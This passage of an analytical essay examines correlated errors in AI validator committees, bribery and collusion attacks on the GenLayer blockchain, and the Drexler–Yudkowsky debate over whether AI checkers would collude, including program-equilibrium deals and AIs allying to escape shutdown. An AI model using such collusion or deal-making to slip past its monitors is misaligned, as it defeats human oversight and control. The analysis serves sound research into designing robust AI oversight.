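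Using models from different companies helps a little. In Kim's data, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often on HELM and 6.6 points more often on Hugging Face than two from different companies, other things being equal. Several 2026 studies instead measured the correlation between errors, which is 0 if one model's mistakes are unrelated to another's and 1 if they always occur together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models on a mixed set of questions and on a harder one. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims, using probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. The table also includes Kohli's nine judges.

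| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Even the larger differences may do little to stop a committee from accepting something false. If two validators wrongly accept bad code with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both accept it is

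p₁p₂ + r √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two validators each accept 20% of bad changes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of bad changes. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving each validator's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, and pairs from the same family accepted 9.8%. With a second type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse, accepting 8.9% against 8.4% for pairs from the same family. Choosing more accurate validators would therefore probably help more than choosing validators from different companies.

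### How many independent votes a committee has

Correlated votes carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The usual measure of this is the *effective number* of voters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine agents with r = 0.5 count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent voters.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average. Each vote scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the probability that it is right. The average of n independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of votes has correlation r, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would have that same variance.

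| Average correlation | 5 agents | 9 agents | 21 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The effective number of independent votes cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between agents, so at a correlation of 0.5 adding agents cannot raise it above two. *RoPoLL* (2026) puts the limit for its pool of judges at about 2.0 or 1.4, depending on the dataset.

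Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member (71.8%). Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

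The formula assumes that all voters are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. These assumptions are never exactly true, but they may be close enough. A method that doesn't assume equal correlations gave Kohli 2.16 votes instead of 2.18.

A more serious limitation is that the effective number describes the variance of the average vote, not the chance that the majority is right. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. The average correlation is 0, so the formula counts three full votes. But these facts fit very different committees:

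- If all three are fully independent, the majority is wrong 50% of the time.
- If either none or exactly two of them are wrong on every question, the majority is wrong 75% of the time.
- If either one or all three are wrong on every question, the majority is wrong 25% of the time.

Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often every model fails at once. In a larger test, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. A designer who wants to know how often the whole committee will be wrong has to count those cases directly.

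### Whether to discount votes that agree

If correlated votes carry less information, a voting rule could give them less weight, which would weaken a bloc of copies. Take the earlier example of an agent with four copies on a committee of nine. If each agent is right 80% of the time, counting the agent and its copies as one voter would raise the committee's accuracy from 80% back to 94%. The rule wouldn't need data on who owned the copies, because it could use their matching votes to identify them.

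But agents also vote alike when they are right. Nine agents might each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. If half the correct answers are "yes", their votes will have a correlation of 0.81 because each agent is usually right. With that figure, the formula would count the nine agents as only 1.2 independent agents.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this mistake by calculating the correlation separately for items whose true answer is positive and those whose true answer is negative. In its data, two models' judgments seemed unusually correlated before this separation. But the method requires knowing the true answers, and a committee usually doesn't know them.

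Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. But the check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

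Reducing the weight of validators that behave alike can give colluders control of a blockchain's votes. *Coordination Collapse and the Optimality of Silence* (Yusuf, 2026), a forum post, suggests multiplying each validator's stake, the money it has put up, by 1 minus the correlation between its behaviour and the average behaviour of all validators. Yusuf argues that this would remove the power of a cartel whose members act identically. However, the rule penalises agreement with the whole group, not agreement within the cartel. If seven of nine equal validators always vote correctly and two colluders always vote the other way, the seven have a correlation of 1 with the average and lose all their weight, so the colluders, whose correlation is −1, decide every vote.

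Yusuf acknowledges that the most serious objection is the penalty on honest agreement, and proposes subtracting the behaviour that honest validators share before calculating the correlation. That requires some way to tell which behaviour is honest. Yusuf also warns that colluders could behave differently from one another until an important vote, then act together. Agents with no partners also have an incentive to vote differently from others, because they could gain weight by casting unusual ballots on questions they don't care about, and a discount meant to limit collusion would then reward manipulation.

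Measuring errors on test questions with known answers avoids penalizing models for being right, but the benefit may be small. Kohli tried weights designed to reduce correlated errors. On one task, they closed about a fifth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, but on another they did worse than an ordinary majority vote. This weighting may also reduce the influence of the best models, since more accurate models tend to share more errors.

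It seems safer to discount only the votes of agents known to be copies, and otherwise to weight votes equally but treat agreement as weaker evidence. If nine agents provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, their unanimous answer shouldn't be treated as nearly certain to be right. For an important decision, running the code or checking a record would probably help more than adding a tenth model.

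## Paid AI validators: the GenLayer blockchain

GenLayer is a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many independent computers. Its validators use language models to vote on questions that ordinary code can't settle. Each validator belongs to an operator, who earns a fee when the validator votes with the majority. This is similar to the naming game, in which agents gained points for matching a partner, whatever letter they both chose.

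### One disputed insurance claim

Suppose an insurance contract on GenLayer pays out if a hurricane hits Florida, and a policyholder claims the money. According to GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* and the project's documentation, the vote goes like this:

1. The protocol draws five validators at random and makes one of them the leader.
2. The leader runs the contract. Its language model reads the news and proposes a result, such as "yes, category 3".
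3. The other four run the contract with their own models and compare their results with the leader's. The contract's developer decides what counts as a match, for example any two answers that confirm a hurricane of roughly the same category in roughly the same place.
4. The validators submit encrypted votes and reveal them only after the voting ends.
5. If a majority agrees with the leader, the network accepts the result. Otherwise a new leader may try.

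The leader also votes. In an example from GenLayer Labs' *GenLayer Fee Distribution Simulator*, a program that models the payments, the leader approves its own proposal, so the proposal needs only two more votes to pass.

GenLayer's chief executive, Albert Castellana, says in *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer* that the average transaction takes about 100 seconds and a result becomes final after 30 minutes. During that wait, an insurer that thinks the storm missed Florida can post a bond and appeal. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators first decide whether to reopen the case. If they reopen it, a new leader proposes a result, and the old and new validators vote on it together. In the simulator, seven new validators decide on the first appeal and eleven vote on the new proposal. Further appeals roughly double these numbers, up to 1,000.

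A successful appellant gets back 1.5 times the bond, and an unsuccessful one loses it. Someone with no other interest in the case should therefore appeal only if the chance of success is above two-thirds, because the possible gain is half the possible loss. The insurer might appeal with a lower chance of success, since winning would also save it the payout.

### Rewards, penalties and launch status

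According to GenLayer, an operator must lock up a stake of at least 42,000 GEN, the network's token, to run a validator. Only the 1,000 validators with the largest stakes can be active at once. Other holders can add their tokens to a validator's stake and share its income, which comes from transaction fees and newly issued tokens.

In the simulator's example, the vote is four to one. The leader earns the basic fee of 200 units plus an extra 100, and the three validators that agree with it earn 200 each. The dissenter earns nothing and pays a penalty, which GenLayer defines as a fixed multiple of the basic fee without specifying the multiple. If an appeal later overturns the result, the original majority pays a penalty instead.

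These rules may change. GenLayer's page on slashing (taking part of a validator's stake) lists only missed deadlines as grounds for it, but the staking page also lists supporting fraudulent transactions. An undated GenLayer roadmap describes fees, penalties and rewards as unfinished. It plans three test networks, then security audits, then the main network. The second test network, Bradbury, opened in March 2026, according to Stakely's *GenLayer launches Bradbury, its new testnet for testing AI within blockchain consensus* (2026). It is meant partly to work out how to reward and penalise honest, lazy and malicious validators.

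The GenLayer Foundation is already promoting wider use of the project. In July, it led a group of 27 companies in launching a standard for settling disputes between AI agents, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026).

### Voting for what the others will say

Suppose a validator earns R for voting with the majority and loses L for voting against it. If at least three of the other four approve the proposal, approving earns R and rejecting costs L. If at least three reject, the payoffs are reversed. If the four split evenly, the validator's own vote makes the majority, so it earns R either way. Let a be the probability that at least three others approve, and b the probability that at least three reject. On average, approving pays more than rejecting by

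(a − b)(R + L)

The validator should therefore approve whenever a is greater than b. Its opinion about the hurricane matters only as a clue to how the others will vote. A higher reward or penalty doesn't change which vote pays better, but it widens the gap in pay between the two votes.

A validator's own judgement is often a good clue to how the others will vote. If each validator is right 80% of the time and half of all proposals are sound, a validator that finds an error should expect most of the others to find it too. If the others vote sincerely, it should also vote sincerely.

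But suppose 90% of proposals are sound. Out of 1,000 proposals, the validator will wrongly find an error in 180 of the 900 sound ones and correctly find one in 80 of the 100 unsound ones. A proposal in which it finds an error is therefore still sound with probability 180/260, or about 69%. If the others vote sincerely and make independent mistakes, a is about 58% and b about 27%. With a reward of 200 and an assumed penalty of 100, approving pays on average about 91 units more than reporting the error. In this example, a validator that finds an error earns more by approving whenever more than 80% of proposals are sound, a threshold equal to the validator's own accuracy.

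Validators could also end up approving everything. Nobody would then gain by rejecting a proposal, and operators could save the cost of running a model. Once the others approve automatically, a penalty for dissent falls on the validator that checks the proposal and finds an error, even though penalties are meant to stop validators from guessing or being lazy, as Riudor says in DefiLlama's *A conversation with David Riudor, founding member of GenLayer*. The risk of a successful appeal deters automatic approval better, if the validators who hear the appeal check the evidence.

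jmlago (2025), in *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus*, a post defending GenLayer's design, answers this objection by pointing to the hidden votes. Suppose strangers must say whether the dog in a photo is black, and each does best by matching the others. They can't see one another's answers, so the photo is the only thing they have to go on, and the safest answer is the true one. This is a good argument when the evidence is clear. But GenLayer's validators vote on whether they agree with a leader, and "agree" is an obvious answer to settle on without looking at any evidence.

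jmlago also calls voting for the expected consensus a dominant strategy. It isn't one in Gibbard's sense, because the best vote depends on what the others do. jmlago does accept that the process converges on the majority view of the validators, which may or may not be true.

The reward for agreement also encourages all operators to choose the most popular model, although GenLayer relies on them to choose a variety. Suppose the other four validators run copies of one model that is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the copies always agree. A better model, right 90% of the time with independent errors, would match them on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of questions and lose money on the other 26%, while a fifth copy would never lose money.

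### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

*The P + epsilon Attack*, a 2015 post by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, describes a way to exploit such rewards. P is the reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount. A briber promises P + epsilon to anyone who casts a false vote, but only if the false side loses. The table shows what one validator receives if P is 200, epsilon is 1 and there is no penalty for being in the minority.

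| The validator's vote | Most others vote truthfully | Most others vote falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 200 | 0 |
| False, without the bribe | 0 | 200 |
| False, with the bribe | 201 | 200 |

Without the bribe, a validator earns more by voting with the others. The bribe makes a false vote earn more in both columns, and if the other four split evenly, either vote earns 200. If every validator follows this reasoning, the false side wins and the briber pays nothing.

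The briber still needs enough money to make the promise believable. At most two of five validators can be on the losing side, so 402 units are enough. If minority voters also lose 100 units, the briber must promise 301 units each, or 602 in total. At 301 units each, a vote of all 1,000 validators would require about 150,000 units in the worst case.

A program on a blockchain could hold the bribe money and pay it out automatically, so validators wouldn't have to trust the briber. GenLayer's encrypted votes wouldn't prevent this, because validators reveal them at the end of the round. Random selection wouldn't either, because the offer can be open to any validator the protocol selects. Validators also wouldn't need to organise anything to accept a standing offer, so jmlago's argument that anonymous validators have too little time to organise collusion doesn't apply here.

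The bribe could also be small compared with the amount in dispute. GenLayer advertises that a transaction typically costs less than a dollar, so each of the five validators earns only a few cents in fees. The insurance claim might be worth thousands of dollars.

Appeals make the attack harder. A validator that takes the bribe pays a penalty if a later round overturns the false result, so the bribe is worth taking only if the operator expects that result to survive any appeals. The briber can extend the offer to later rounds, but only with a larger deposit. The attack also fails if most operators never look for bribes, or care more about honest voting than about a tiny gain.

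### Validators that only want the right answer

Removing the payments would not guarantee sincere votes. In 1996 David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that jurors who all want the correct verdict can have good reason to vote against their own evidence. Their argument is related to the earlier one about nine jurors, but the outcome depends on what the jurors believed before seeing any evidence.

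Suppose 90% of proposals are sound and a validator finds an error in one. Its vote matters only if the other four validators split two to two. If they vote sincerely, their findings cancel out, so the validator has only the 90% starting figure and its own finding to go on. The proposal is then still sound with probability 69%, so the validator should approve it.

Always approving helps the group up to a point. If all five validators vote sincerely, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. If one always approves, this rises to 95.7%, because the committee makes better use of the fact that most proposals are sound. With two, it falls back to 94.4%. With three or more, the committee accepts every proposal and is right 90% of the time. The validators would therefore do best to agree in advance on which one of them will ignore its evidence.

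Requiring unanimity can make matters worse, as Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998. Suppose a proposal needs all five approvals, half of all proposals are sound, and wrongly accepting a proposal is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. If validators vote sincerely, an unsound proposal passes only when all five miss the error, which happens 0.03% of the time. But one validator's rejection changes the outcome only if the other four approve, and four approvals suggest the proposal is sound.

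If all five reason the same way, they reach an equilibrium in which a validator that finds an error still approves about 56% of the time. Each therefore approves an unsound proposal with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.56, or about 0.64, and all five approve it about 11% of the time. Under a simple majority with sincere votes, the figure is 6%, so requiring more approvals could make the system less safe. The unanimity rule also blocks 37% of sound proposals.

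These results apply to voters that work out when their vote matters. A language model that compares two weather reports probably doesn't do this unless its operator asks it to.

### Capturing a committee

A few colluding validators can make a committee of five much more likely to choose the wrong answer. In the table, the colluders all vote for the wrong answer, and each honest validator is right 80% of the time, independently of the rest.

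| Colluders | Correct votes needed from the honest validators | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 94% |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 82% |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 51% |
| 3 | Impossible | 0% |

Random selection makes it difficult to get several colluders onto the same committee. If an attacker's validators have a 10% chance of filling each seat, they win three or more seats on about 0.9% of committees. This rises to 5.8% with a 20% chance per seat and 21% with a one-third chance. But an attacker who can submit false claims repeatedly could wait for a committee with enough colluders and have them vote honestly the rest of the time.

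The chance of selection depends on a validator's weight, which GenLayer calculates as

(0.6 × own stake + 0.4 × stake from others)^0.5

GenLayer says the square root prevents large holders from dominating, since doubling a stake raises its weight by only about 41%. But it also gives owners more weight if they split a stake among several validators. An owner who splits 4.2 million of their own GEN among a hundred validators, with 42,000 in each, has ten times the weight they would have with a single validator.

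Splitting stake matters even more in the last appeal, when every validator takes part. Suppose 100 honest validators have staked 420,000 GEN each, and an attacker adds 101 validators with the minimum stake. The attacker has about 9% of the total stake and 24% of the selection weight, enough to win a majority on about one in ten committees of five. But it owns more than half of the validators, so if each has one vote, as in the simulator, it wins any case that reaches the full set. jmlago assumes that colluders would need more than half of the total stake. The cap of 1,000 validators offers some protection, because if honest operators fill all the places, an attacker needs larger stakes to displace them.

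Appeals help only if the validators as a whole lean towards the truth. jmlago gives the condition for a large committee with a share α of malicious validators. Honest validators must be right with a probability of at least

1 / [2(1 − α)]

because the correct votes, a share (1 − α)p of the total, have to make up at least half. For α = 10% the minimum is about 56%, and for 30% it is 71%. For 40% it is 83%, so honest validators that are right 80% of the time would not be enough. In that case, each appeal makes the result worse. A correct majority has a 51% chance with five validators, 40% with 25 and only about 2% with 1,000. If colluders make up 20% of the validators instead, the correct votes average 64% and larger committees do better.

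There seem to be no public reports of a successful bribe or takeover of a GenLayer vote. This isn't strong evidence that the design works, because validators on a test network have little to gain by cheating. GenLayer Labs uses the simulator to check 24 properties of the payment rules, for example that the amounts paid in and out are equal and that nobody profits from disruption. These checks can find mistakes in the rules, but they don't show how operators would respond to a bribe.

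### The one-third limit and shared models

Many blockchains and other distributed systems rely on *Byzantine fault tolerance*, which keeps the non-faulty computers in agreement even when others crash, send false information or send different messages to different recipients. Classical protocols of this kind need at least 3f + 1 computers to tolerate f faulty ones, so fewer than a third may be faulty.

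The limit comes from counting the members that two voting groups must share. Up to f faulty computers may stay silent, so a system of n computers must be able to act on n − f votes. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members. If n − 2f is no greater than f, all the shared members could be faulty, and they could vote for A in one group and for B in the other. The system might then record two conflicting results. To prevent this, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f. With four computers and one fault, any two groups of three share at least two members, at least one of which is honest. With three computers and one fault, two groups of two may share only the faulty computer.

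Agreement on a result doesn't make it correct. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that needs to free up disk space, misunderstands a folder named "active", and orders the deletion of a database's only usable backups. A fault-tolerant system would carry out that order on every computer.

The fault limit also offers less protection when validators share a model. Ten validators can tolerate three faults. If each independently misjudges 5% of inputs, four or more misjudge the same input about 0.1% of the time. If six of them run the same model and always fail together, the system exceeds its limit about 5% of the time. An attacker who finds a text that fools that model can cause this at will.

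jmlago argues that validators with the same model still vote independently if each uses its own random seed, the number that determines the random choices in its output. This is true of repeated answers to a single question, but it doesn't make errors independent across questions. In Ding's runs, GPT-4.1 often gave the same wrong answer almost every time it was asked.

jmlago recognises shared bias as a separate problem and suggests giving validators different roles, such as a sceptical lawyer or a financial auditor. GenLayer also promotes the use of different models. Both should help a little, but Kohli's judges from different model families still made strongly correlated errors, so a large committee may contain only a few effective independent votes. GenLayer's other defence is to filter inputs and randomly vary the prompts, which makes it harder to write a text that hijacks every model.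 Neither measure would do much about a false news report in ordinary language that all the validators read and believe.

### Semantic Quorum Assurance and AgentCity

Semantic Quorum Assurance, designed by He and Yu, is a system for reviewing changes that AI agents propose to cloud computing systems, such as opening a firewall. The agent submits the exact change with a signed record of the evidence it used, and a panel of validators votes on the change. The validators can read data but can't change anything, and they come from different model families and have different specialties, such as security or databases. Votes from validators with better records count for more, certain specialists have a veto, and riskier changes need stronger approval. A separate program carries out the change only after checking the signed votes.

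This design assumes errors are correlated, unlike the jury theorem that GenLayer cites. He and Yu estimate the correlation between each pair of validators from past cases where the right decision is known. If two validators share a model family and no better evidence is available, the system may treat their errors as perfectly correlated. These estimates could still be wrong for a new kind of change.

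He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 scenarios. Excluding ambiguous scenarios, a single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the full system approved 0.3%, with a typical delay of 1.5 to 4 seconds. Diversity alone probably can't explain such a large drop. Even if five validators each approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and made independent errors, a simple majority would approve 4.7%. The vetoes and stricter thresholds probably account for much of the improvement, and they may also block more safe changes.

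The drop in unsafe approvals is evidence about mistakes but not about bribery. The system's operator keeps the list of validators and doesn't have to pay them for agreeing, so the system avoids GenLayer's incentive problem. But this works only if everyone affected trusts the operator, whereas GenLayer is meant for parties that don't trust each other.

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a system for agents that belong to many different owners. The agents vote on rules and write them as programs on a blockchain, ordinary software carries them out, and humans settle disputes. Every agent has a registered human owner, who receives its rewards and penalties. This makes it riskier for an owner to run secret copies than on a network that identifies only stakes, as long as owners can't register under false names.

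AgentCity relies on most owners being reasonable and on each owner keeping their agent in line. Even if owners mean well, a thousand of them could use the same model, and their agents could all make the same mistake. The system also depends on a few built-in agents that hold fixed offices but can't vote. One of them coordinates the debates and could have some of the power of a chair who sets the agenda. Ruan and Zhang leave for later work the question of how to reduce the trust these offices require.

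For votes on rules, agents rank the proposals, and the system elects any option that beats every other one head-to-head. Ruan and Zhang say such methods are proven to resist capture. Green-Armytage found that Minimax, one of these methods, was far more vulnerable to voting blocs than instant runoff, which suggests more caution. Ruan and Zhang also note that an earlier study of these methods among AI agents tested only sincere voters.

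They describe an experiment in which 50 to 1,000 agents share a limited pool of resources. The design, which they fixed in advance, tests whether the agents divide up work, make their own rules and stay aligned with their owners as the group grows. A useful addition would be to offer some of the agents a P + epsilon bribe before a vote and see how many accept.

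## Whether AI checkers can be kept from colluding: Drexler's proposal and its critics

GenLayer and Semantic Quorum Assurance both use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems. The general worry is that an AI monitor may side with the system it monitors. This would matter most with superintelligent systems, which far exceed human ability, because people couldn't check their work without help from other AI.

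### Many systems that propose and criticize

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes using many AI systems that each do a limited task, and objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. Some systems would propose answers and others would look for faults in them. No system would have to be trustworthy on its own, because a deceptive answer would succeed only if the critics let it through.

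A common objection is that AI checkers would collude. Drexler argues that this depends on how people set them up, and lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | The plan still works | The plan fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
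| Contact | Free communication | A few limited channels |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions, mostly hidden |
| Shared knowledge | Everyone knows the situation | Systems don't know the situation |

Drexler thinks good engineering already favours most of the right-hand column. Several competing systems produce better answers than one, a fixed model gives more stable results than one that keeps learning, and a system trained for one task needn't know much about the others.

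The first two conditions work together. Suppose a proposal contains a hidden flaw, and each critic has an independent 10% chance of exposing it instead of joining the plot. The flaw survives ten critics with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and fifty critics with probability of about 0.5%. This calculation assumes that one report is enough to expose the flaw. If a majority of critics must object, the plot can succeed despite many defectors. The calculation also assumes that critics act independently, since copies that always act alike count as one critic.

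A single faulty critic could also block every proposal, so someone must be able to confirm each reported fault. The scheme therefore suits problems where faults are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as finding an input that crashes a program.

A small game shows how rewards and memory affect collusion. Two AI systems, P and Q, have each hidden a flaw in their own work, and each checks the other's. The table gives P's payoff first.

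| | Q stays silent | Q reports |
|---|---|---|
| P stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| P reports | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

P gets one point more by reporting, whatever Q does, and the same is true for Q. So both report and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed silent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a designer who rewards critics for exposing faults is trying to create one between them.

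Repeated checking can undo this. Suppose that after each round P and Q will check each other again with probability δ, and each threatens to report in every later round if the other ever reports. Staying silent is then worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, while reporting now is worth 4 plus δ/(1 − δ) from later rounds. Silence is at least as good as reporting if δ is 1/3 or more.

The threat doesn't work if the systems forget earlier rounds or can't see what the other did. Drexler would therefore use fixed models that treat each question as new. Hiding the reports, as in a secret ballot, keeps each system from seeing what the other reported. Choosing checkers at random, as GenLayer does, makes the same two less likely to meet again.

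AI systems with opposed goals can have nothing to gain from colluding. *On heterogeneous objectives* (Christiano, 2015) gives generative adversarial networks as a simple example of a system whose parts have different objectives. One network produces artificial examples, such as pictures, while another tries to tell them from real ones. In the standard version, one network's gain is the other's loss, so no deal within that game can benefit both.

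Deception is risky for a system that sees only one question, because it may not be able to tell whether it is being tested. Drexler accepts that a superintelligent system might infer a lot about its situation, but it would then also infer that hostile critics unlike itself were checking its answers. In another essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most selfish system.

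### Programs that read each other's code

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code. Game theorists have studied a simple version of this idea, which Moshe Tennenholtz named *program equilibrium* in 2004. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and the program reads the other player's program before acting.

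Suppose P and Q play the game above once, and each submits this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, stay silent. Otherwise, report.*

Both programs stay silent, so P and Q get 3 each. If Q submits anything else, P's program reports, and Q gets at most 1. Neither P nor Q can gain by switching programs, so silence is now an equilibrium. The program is also safe to use, because it never stays silent against a program that would report it.

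P and Q don't need to remember anything, exchange messages or meet again. Rewards for reporting also have to be larger when players can read each other's code. Suppose the designer adds a bonus r for every report. Without code-reading, no bonus is needed, since reporting already gives a higher payoff. Against this program, a player that switches to reporting gets at most 1 + r, so r must be more than 2 to break the deal.

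Requiring identical programs is fragile, because even an extra space in one of them would end the cooperation. A more flexible program could search for a proof that the other will stay silent, and stay silent itself if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs can cooperate if they search for long enough, even though each program's choice depends on the other's.

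Let S be the statement that both programs stay silent. If a proof of S exists, both programs will find it and stay silent, which makes S true. The programs can prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. A proof of S therefore exists, and both programs stay silent.

For this to work in practice, each system must verify that the code it reads is the code that will make the decision, and that nobody will replace or override it. It must also work out what the code will do. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can use them to prove what it will do. An agent with a copy of the other model could run it to see what it usually does, but this wouldn't bind the other model to act the same way when it makes the decision. Keeping the models' weights secret from one another would make even prediction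 harder, except between copies of the same model.

Yudkowsky is concerned with much more capable systems, which might reason about the probable contents of each other's code without seeing it. In one example, an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs microscopic machines, and another that secretly wants to make paperclips checks the design. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants, but the checker must be able to verify the commitment, which Yudkowsky thinks requires more than human-level intelligence.

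In a simpler version, the designer hides code for a new superintelligence in its design. The checker can see that this superintelligence would divide the universe between the two of them, so it doesn't need to trust the designer. No reward people could offer for reporting the hidden code would be worth as much as half the universe.

Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't join such deals because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He concludes that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and not with humanity.

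### The dispute over what this proves

Drexler has replied that dismissing a promising approach would take something like a theorem, not a vague appeal to how clever the systems would be. He claims only that some designs prevent collusion, so an example of a design that fails doesn't refute the claim.

This is logically correct but not much help to someone deciding what to build, who needs to know how likely a given design is to work. Some of Drexler's conditions look hard to meet with language models, which learn from much of the same text and often work over the internet, where contact is hard to restrict. Copies of one model may well cooperate, too. Drexler suggests treating copies as a single source of information, denying them a shared clock so that they can't coordinate the timing of their actions, and rerunning them from a saved state to see how they behave in other circumstances.

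Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but asks how those systems could prevent a disaster when stronger ones arrive. Drexler would use the weaker systems to plan, test and build defences in advance. Yudkowsky also thinks it would be safer to build one system for a narrow engineering job and keep it from thinking about minds. A system that checks other AIs for deception has to be good at reasoning about deception, which is itself a risk.

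Another disagreement is about whether AIs with different goals would be natural allies. If each wants to control the future, they are rivals, and one might side with people against the other. But even rivals can gain from an alliance. Suppose each AI gets a payoff of 1 if it ends up in control and 0 otherwise. If people shut both down, each gets 0. If they escape together and toss a coin for control, each has an expected payoff of ½.

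The alliance would lose its appeal if the two AIs' goals were exact opposites. If each got −1 when the other won, the coin toss would be worth 0 on average, the same as being shut down. Yudkowsky agrees that one such AI might betray the other, but doubts that anyone can train systems to have exactly opposite goals.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs could form alliances without reading each other's code or using any unusual decision theory. That may be right, but such alliances need another source of trust, such as messages or a record of past cooperation. Drexler's limits on contact and memory should therefore work better against them than against systems that can verify each other's intentions.

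The limits may no longer arise as naturally as Drexler expected. As *collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* points out, developers now train agents to coordinate on coding tasks too large for any one of them. The essay says it is unnatural to expect such agents to cooperate with people but not with each other. Many of these agents also keep notes and exchange messages, which puts them in the left-hand column of Drexler's table. A company could still train its checkers separately from the team whose work they check, and keep the two apart.

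The two sides are partly arguing about different cases. Yudkowsky's example has one designer and one checker, so a single deal is enough. In a large group where any member can expose the plot, every member must accept the deal and expect all the others to accept it too. That should be much harder to arrange, unless the members can verify one another's commitments as easily as the two programs did.

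### Five measures from human institutions

Societies have long experience of preventing collusion among people and companies. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts these measures into five groups and suggests a version of each for AI agents. The work is conceptual, so it offers measures to try but does not show how well they would work.

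| Measure | Example among people | Version for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016. | Reduce an agent's reward, take away tools or exclude it. |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the truck cartel. | Spare the first agent to confess, and reward agents that report others. |
| Monitoring and auditing | Authorities screen bids for suspicious patterns. | Log messages and actions, and audit some cases at random. |
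| Market design | Bidders submit sealed bids. | Hide or delay information about other agents, and mix different models. |
| Governance | Agencies rotate their inspectors. | Rotate models, and separate those who oversee agents from those who run them. |

Leniency is closest to Drexler's reward for exposing faults. It is meant to make each member of a cartel fear that another will confess first. Idowu and colleagues describe Banerjee's proposal for pricing programs, which also deals with retaliation. The first program to cut its price gets a guaranteed income if the others then cut theirs to punish it. In theory, this makes the cartel collapse immediately, so nobody has to pay the guarantee.

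Rewards for reporting might also lead an agent to accuse honest rivals, or a pair to take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. The reward therefore has to be large enough to break up a cartel but not so large that starting one becomes profitable.

Idowu and colleagues also recognise that agents might corrupt the AI systems that oversee them. Adding another overseer does not solve this problem, because that overseer could be corrupted too.

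### Fines in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested sanctions in an experiment where two language models each ran a firm that made two products. In every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total supply rose. The models couldn't talk to each other, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits and kept notes on their strategy. The prompt told each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit.

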